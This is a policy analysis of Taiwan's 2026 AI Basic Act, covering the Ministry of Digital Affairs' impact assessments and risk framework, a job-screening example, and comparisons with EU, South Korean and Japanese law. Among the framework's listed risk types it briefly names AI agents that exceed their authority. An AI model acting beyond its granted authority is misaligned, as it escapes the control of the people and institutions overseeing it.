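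Article 4's provisions on data gave something to both rights groups and companies. The article keeps data minimisation without ASIFMA's qualification and still promotes the reuse of non-sensitive data only. Compared with the NSTC draft, it adds respect for trade secrets, which helps companies. It also makes the reuse of data subject to the constitutional right to privacy, which partly addresses TAHR's fear that reuse would clash with data protection law. The Act did not resolve the European chamber's concern about copyright because, as 章 explains, it leaves the government to sort out the rights in training data.

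AmCham Taiwan (2026) praised the government for introducing the Act as a foundation for responsible AI development. In an opinion paper completed after the vote, the National Human Rights Commission credited the Act with a preliminary governance framework but found no mechanism for checking whether the government carries out the Act's rules on risk, accountability, remedies and compensation. The commission recommended human rights impact assessments whenever the government develops or uses high-risk AI, with the people affected taking part. It also wanted people to have a right to human review when an agency's AI decision seriously affects them.

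### The impact assessments on children, human rights and gender

The resolution parliament adopted with the Act gave the government three months to assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. The Ministry of Digital Affairs released the three reports on 22 March 2026, one day before the deadline, according to its *AI Impact Assessment*.

For these assessments, MODA surveyed opinion about AI in general, whereas the commission and Access Now had proposed assessing specific systems. An assessment of the Ministry of Justice's reoffending tool, for example, would examine the tool, its data and the people it had scored. According to its human rights report, MODA consulted about 30 experts and received 38 valid questionnaires from experts and government agencies. Respondents scored 18 risk scenarios, adapted to each report's subject, from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. MODA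 multiplied the two scores to get a risk value of up to 25. In the gender report, deepfakes averaged 4.58 for likelihood and 4.26 for impact, giving a risk value of 19.52.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, came in the top three every time.

| Report | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Deepfakes used for fraud or extortion (18.62) | Algorithms that push particular content (18.06) | Content unsuitable for children (17.22) |
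| Human rights | Cyberattacks that AI makes easier (19.11) | Illegal or harmful content (18.96) | Deepfakes (18.60) |
| Gender | Deepfakes (19.52) | AI messages used for harassment and fraud (18.06) | Content involving gender-based violence (18.02) |

In the children's report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) mentions cases in which people had run pupils' images through "undressing" software and spread the results online. The National Human Rights Commission had heard similar accounts from schools. Taiwan recorded 4,486 reports of child sexual exploitation in 2024, of which 3,104 involved making, spreading or selling sexual images and similar material, but the statistics did not show how many involved AI. The commission asked the government to start counting cases involving AI.

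The scores are therefore informed guesses. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) acknowledges that the short timetable left little room for first-hand evidence from the people affected. As a result, the children's report has hardly any evidence from children or those who care for them. The ministry warns against using the scores to compare the three reports or set policy priorities.

Most of the top-ranked risks involve people misusing AI to attack, deceive or abuse others. The rights groups had worried more about decisions by institutions, which ranked lower. In the human rights report, decisions by governments or companies without human review or a way to appeal came sixth, and decisions that nobody could explain came eleventh. Respondents thought unexplained decisions were almost as likely as deepfakes (4.50 against 4.55), but gave them the second-lowest impact score of the 18 scenarios.

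The executive's argument that existing law already covers AI's harms works fairly well for sexual deepfakes but less well for automated decisions. In the gender report, 數位發展部 notes that parliament amended four laws in 2023 to provide for reporting and removing sexual deepfakes. In the children's report, it says that experts called for a complaints mechanism in almost every scenario, and it describes the lack of one as a gap in governance. The experts also suggested keeping human review for major decisions about children and giving families ways to have data deleted and to seek compensation.

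The Ministry of Digital Affairs says these suggestions are material for further study, not government commitments. It also says it is considering a standing mechanism to repeat the assessments regularly. The children's report identifies one firmer protection in Article 5 of the Act, which requires AI applications involving children to carry clear notices or warnings if an assessment finds them to be higher-risk.

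## How much risk regulation does the enacted law contain, compared with the EU, South Korea and Japan?

The Act deals with risk mainly in Articles 5, 16, 17 and 18. Because the Act binds the government and sets no fines, these articles will affect companies only when a ministry writes new rules under another statute or enforces existing ones.

### The risk articles

Under Article 5 of the official text, the government should prevent AI applications from infringing people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or from damaging social order, national security or the environment. The list also includes bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation and fakery, and ends with the words "in violation of relevant laws and regulations", which could qualify the whole list or only its later items. If they qualify the whole list, Article 5 covers only harms that other laws already forbid.

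The second paragraph comes closest to a duty on companies. A product or system that a sector regulator, in consultation with MODA, identifies as high-risk must "clearly mark precautions or warnings". The Act does not specify who must do the marking or what happens if nobody does. The paragraph opens with the best interests of children, so a narrow reading would limit the warnings to products that affect them. MODA's framework calls for regulators to require warnings on any high-risk application.

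Article 16, which covers the framework and the sector rules, keeps the discretion that the cabinet's draft gave regulators. They must write rules "as the risk management of AI applications requires" and help industries write their own guidelines and codes of conduct.

Article 17 applies only to high-risk applications. The government must define who is responsible for them and under what conditions, and must set up "remedies, compensation or insurance". Because of the "or", a ministry could arguably comply with an insurance scheme alone, without giving injured people any new claim. As in the cabinet's draft, the exemption for research ends once testing begins in real-world conditions, so Article 17 would cover a pilot of recruitment software on real candidates.

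Article 18 sets the Act's only fixed deadline, giving ministries until January 2028 to revise their rules and fill gaps. The deadline does not guarantee new risk rules, because a ministry that sees no need for them under Article 16 may also see no gap to fill under Article 18.

Government agencies have shorter deadlines for their own use of AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they have six months to assess the risks of AI they already use and 12 months to adopt rules of use or internal controls. Article 19, which contains these duties, gives no dates. Counted from the day the Act took effect, the first deadline passed in July 2026 and the second falls in January 2027.

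### How MODA's framework works

The Ministry of Digital Affairs had aimed to publish the risk classification framework in the first quarter of 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. The framework was issued in July and took effect immediately, the Central News Agency reported, leaving regulators about 18 months before the Article 18 deadline. The framework does not bind companies. In its online summary, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, the ministry says it expects regulators to turn the framework into "legally binding and directly enforceable" rules for their own fields.

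MODA's framework has regulators work through four steps, with a separate assessment for each use of AI:

1. List the ways their industry uses or plans to use AI, the technology involved and the people affected.
2. Check each use against 20 types of risk.
3. Decide whether any of those risks could cause serious harm.
4. Compare the risks with existing rules and fill the gaps.

The 20 types fall into three categories. Eight are flaws in the AI system, such as security holes, decisions nobody can explain, and bias. Six arise when people use a system, such as excessive trust in its advice, deepfake fraud, and AI agents that exceed their authority. The last six are effects on society and the environment, including concentrated power, worse jobs, and energy use. The framework excludes military AI.

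The Chinese title of MODA's framework uses the word 分類, sorting by kind. *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, an article on the EU's AI Act by the law professor Lin Ching-fu (林勤富, 2025), uses 分級, sorting by grade, for the EU's system. Accordingly, MODA does not rank its 20 types, and its framework grades applications only by separating high-risk ones from all others. In English summaries of the NSTC's 2024 draft, the rules for each industry were "graded", whereas in Article 16 of the Act they are "risk-based".

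#### A strict test for high risk

In the third step, regulators must ignore existing laws, administrative measures and technical safeguards. They ask only whether the application could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, even if it has not done so yet. For example, if a bank uses software to score loan applicants and an employee reviews every rejection, the software can still be high-risk because the review does not count at this stage.

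The framework contains no fixed list of high-risk uses. An annex gives examples of serious harm for each type of risk, but MODA describes them as illustrations that cannot replace case-by-case judgement. Some are surprisingly broad, such as the systematic use of unlicensed content to train generative AI where this deprives journalists or artists of their main income. The annex classes this loss as a serious harm to basic rights, although parliament had left the principle on intellectual property out of the Act. Another example is AI training that uses enough energy to affect Taiwan's carbon targets. If regulators applied these examples literally, the high-risk category could become very large.

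Regulators can also postpone the decision by ticking "hard to judge", the form's third option besides yes and no. They must then monitor the application, collect data and opinions, and assess it again in the next round.

#### A flexible response

Existing safeguards come back into the picture in the fourth step. The regulator rates the current rules as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent, and plans new measures for any risk they do not fully cover. The options include:

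- codes of conduct written by the industry, with possible preference in government purchasing for companies that adopt them
- guidance and training
- requests for information, and labels on AI-generated content
- review before launch, including impact assessments and audits by outside bodies
- restrictions or bans

For a high-risk application, the regulator must also require warnings and carry out the Article 17 duties on liability and remedies. Any other measure is at its discretion, subject to proportionality.

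MODA's framework makes it harder to restrict or ban a harmful use of AI than Article 16 of the Act does. The regulator must also find that current technology cannot effectively control or reduce the risk. A regulator could therefore leave a harmful application on the market because a technical fix seemed possible. If the two texts conflict, the Act should prevail, since it gives MODA the authority to write the framework.

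MODA describes its framework as centered on "technological innovation and industrial development", with support and guidance coming first. Regulators must weigh what society loses by not adopting AI, and must state on the form whether each new measure might affect innovation. This makes some sense, because a hospital that refuses a good diagnostic tool can also harm patients. But the framework sets no deadline for completing the forms and does not require regulators to publish them, so outsiders may find it hard to check how a ministry weighed AI's benefits against its risks.

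#### Sector rules so far

No regulator appears to have issued binding rules based on the framework by early December 2026. The National Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, issued guidance on 10 June, four weeks before MODA published the framework. It advised broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in news reports clearly and consistently, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). The framework later recommended light measures of this sort, but the guidance came too early to have followed its four steps.

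Before the Act passed, Lin argued that Taiwan favoured industrial innovation over regulation and lacked both an overall strategy and laws for individual sectors. The Act and the framework partly provide a strategy, but most of the sector laws are still missing.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

In Taiwan, the Ministry of Labor would be the natural regulator of a program that reads CVs, scores the candidates and passes the top 20 to an employer.

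The ministry would first describe the program and identify the developer, the employer and the applicants as the people involved. Among the 20 types of risk, it would probably tick bias, lack of explanation, privacy and excessive reliance on the software. The question of serious harm should then be fairly easy to answer, because the annex to MODA's framework gives systematic discrimination in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights. The ministry could still decide that a simpler program, such as one that only checks whether candidates have attached a diploma, is not high-risk.

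The ministry would next look at existing law and, following the argument in MODA's human rights assessment, might conclude that the ban on employment discrimination covers the problem. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know how the program scored the other candidates will struggle to prove discrimination.

A case from the United States supports both sides of this argument. As Lin recounts, the Department of Justice used an existing housing law against Meta, whose algorithm had used race, sex and religion in choosing who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled in 2022, paid a penalty and stopped using the tool. Lin accepts that this shows existing law can be applied to algorithms, but warns that without a dedicated framework, each agency has to investigate case by case and will miss some.

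Even if the Ministry of Labor rated existing law as sufficient, the program would remain high-risk, because the high-risk classification does not take existing law into account. The ministry would have to require a warning and arrange for liability and remedies. It could also require an audit or a complaints channel, but the Act does not oblige it to. The warning might not help applicants much, because Article 5 puts it on the product, which the employer buys, and does not require anyone to show it to the applicants.

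#### The same program in the EU

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, already covers employment, and Euronews (2025) gives software that analyses CVs as an example. The developer must train and test the program on data that meets quality standards, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the program and assign competent staff to oversee it. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

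Under the EU Act, a developer can argue that a program in a listed field poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow clerical task. This resembles the self-rating that ASIFMA wanted in Taiwan, except that the developer must document its reasoning before the program goes on sale, and the authorities can ask to see it. The exception does not cover programs that build profiles of applicants and rank them.

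These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Hiring software and other stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

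The Omnibus also lets employers that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination. An employer could check, for example, whether its hiring program rejects more candidates from one ethnic group. ASIFMA had sought similar flexibility in Taiwan without success.

The EU's high-risk rules for hiring software are now due to apply in December 2027, only six weeks before Taiwan's deadline for revising its laws, so the two are closer in timing than the usual contrast between them suggests. In late 2026, neither law's high-risk rules protect job applicants yet. But EU developers can already read what they will have to do, while their Taiwanese competitors know only that their government should have finished revising its rules by January 2028, and those rules might add nothing for hiring software.

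Some Taiwanese developers will have to follow the EU's AI Act anyway, because it covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Taipei firm that sells its screening program to a German employer would need the documentation and testing for that sale, whatever the Ministry of Labor decides.

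### The four laws compared

| | Taiwan | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Government | Developers, users, importers and distributors of AI, including foreign firms | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it | Mainly government; companies are expected to cooperate |
| How the law defines high risk | Sector regulators judge whether a use could seriously harm six interests | List of uses, plus safety parts of regulated products | "High-impact AI" in listed fields, including hiring | No such category |
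| Prohibited uses | None in the Act; regulators can ban uses under other laws | Ten practices | None | None |
| Penalties | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) | None |
| Main authorities | Sector regulators, with MODA and the NSTC | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister |
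| In force | January 2026; other laws revised by January 2028 | August 2024; high-risk duties from December 2027 | January 2026 | 2025 |

Although the EU loosened some of its AI rules in 2026, the Omnibus also added two prohibitions, on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Taiwan's Act leaves any such ban to other laws.

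#### South Korea

South Korea's AI law is also called a basic act and also promotes the industry, yet it places duties directly on companies. Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and tell users about it. Companies must also label the output of generative AI. This makes South Korea the most awkward comparison for the Taiwanese executive, which had argued that detailed duties do not belong in a basic law.

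South Korea's maximum fine is small by EU standards. Its science ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could come in January 2027 at the earliest.

Korean legislators have started to revise the law, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to the reporter 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills would tighten some rules and loosen others. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that endanger national security, while another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. A third would extend the high-impact category beyond hiring to later decisions about staff, such as which tasks they get.

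South Korea also has trouble keeping its ministries' AI rules consistent. On 6 November, Ha Jung-woo (하정우), vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, promised a common direction, centred on the basic act, for ministries writing or amending AI laws. He said this would make the rules predictable for companies, according to 전자신문's *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026). Taiwan relies on its ministries far more heavily, because its Act itself imposes no duties on companies.

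#### Japan

Japan's law is the closest to Taiwan's in having no penalties and no duties comparable to the EU's. It is lighter than Taiwan's in that it has no high-risk category and does not require ministries to write risk rules. The government can only investigate and give guidance and advice.

Japan may soon add safety duties and penalties to its AI law. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. The government could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). 日本時事新聞 also reported that the group presented an outline a week later that would cover foreign companies and penalize only companies that defy a reporting duty or an order.

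The Japanese proposal targets powerful models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. It would do little for a job applicant rejected by a much simpler program. MODA's framework includes dangerous capabilities among its 20 types of risk, but it leaves each ministry to deal with them in its own industry, and a general-purpose model does not belong to any one industry.
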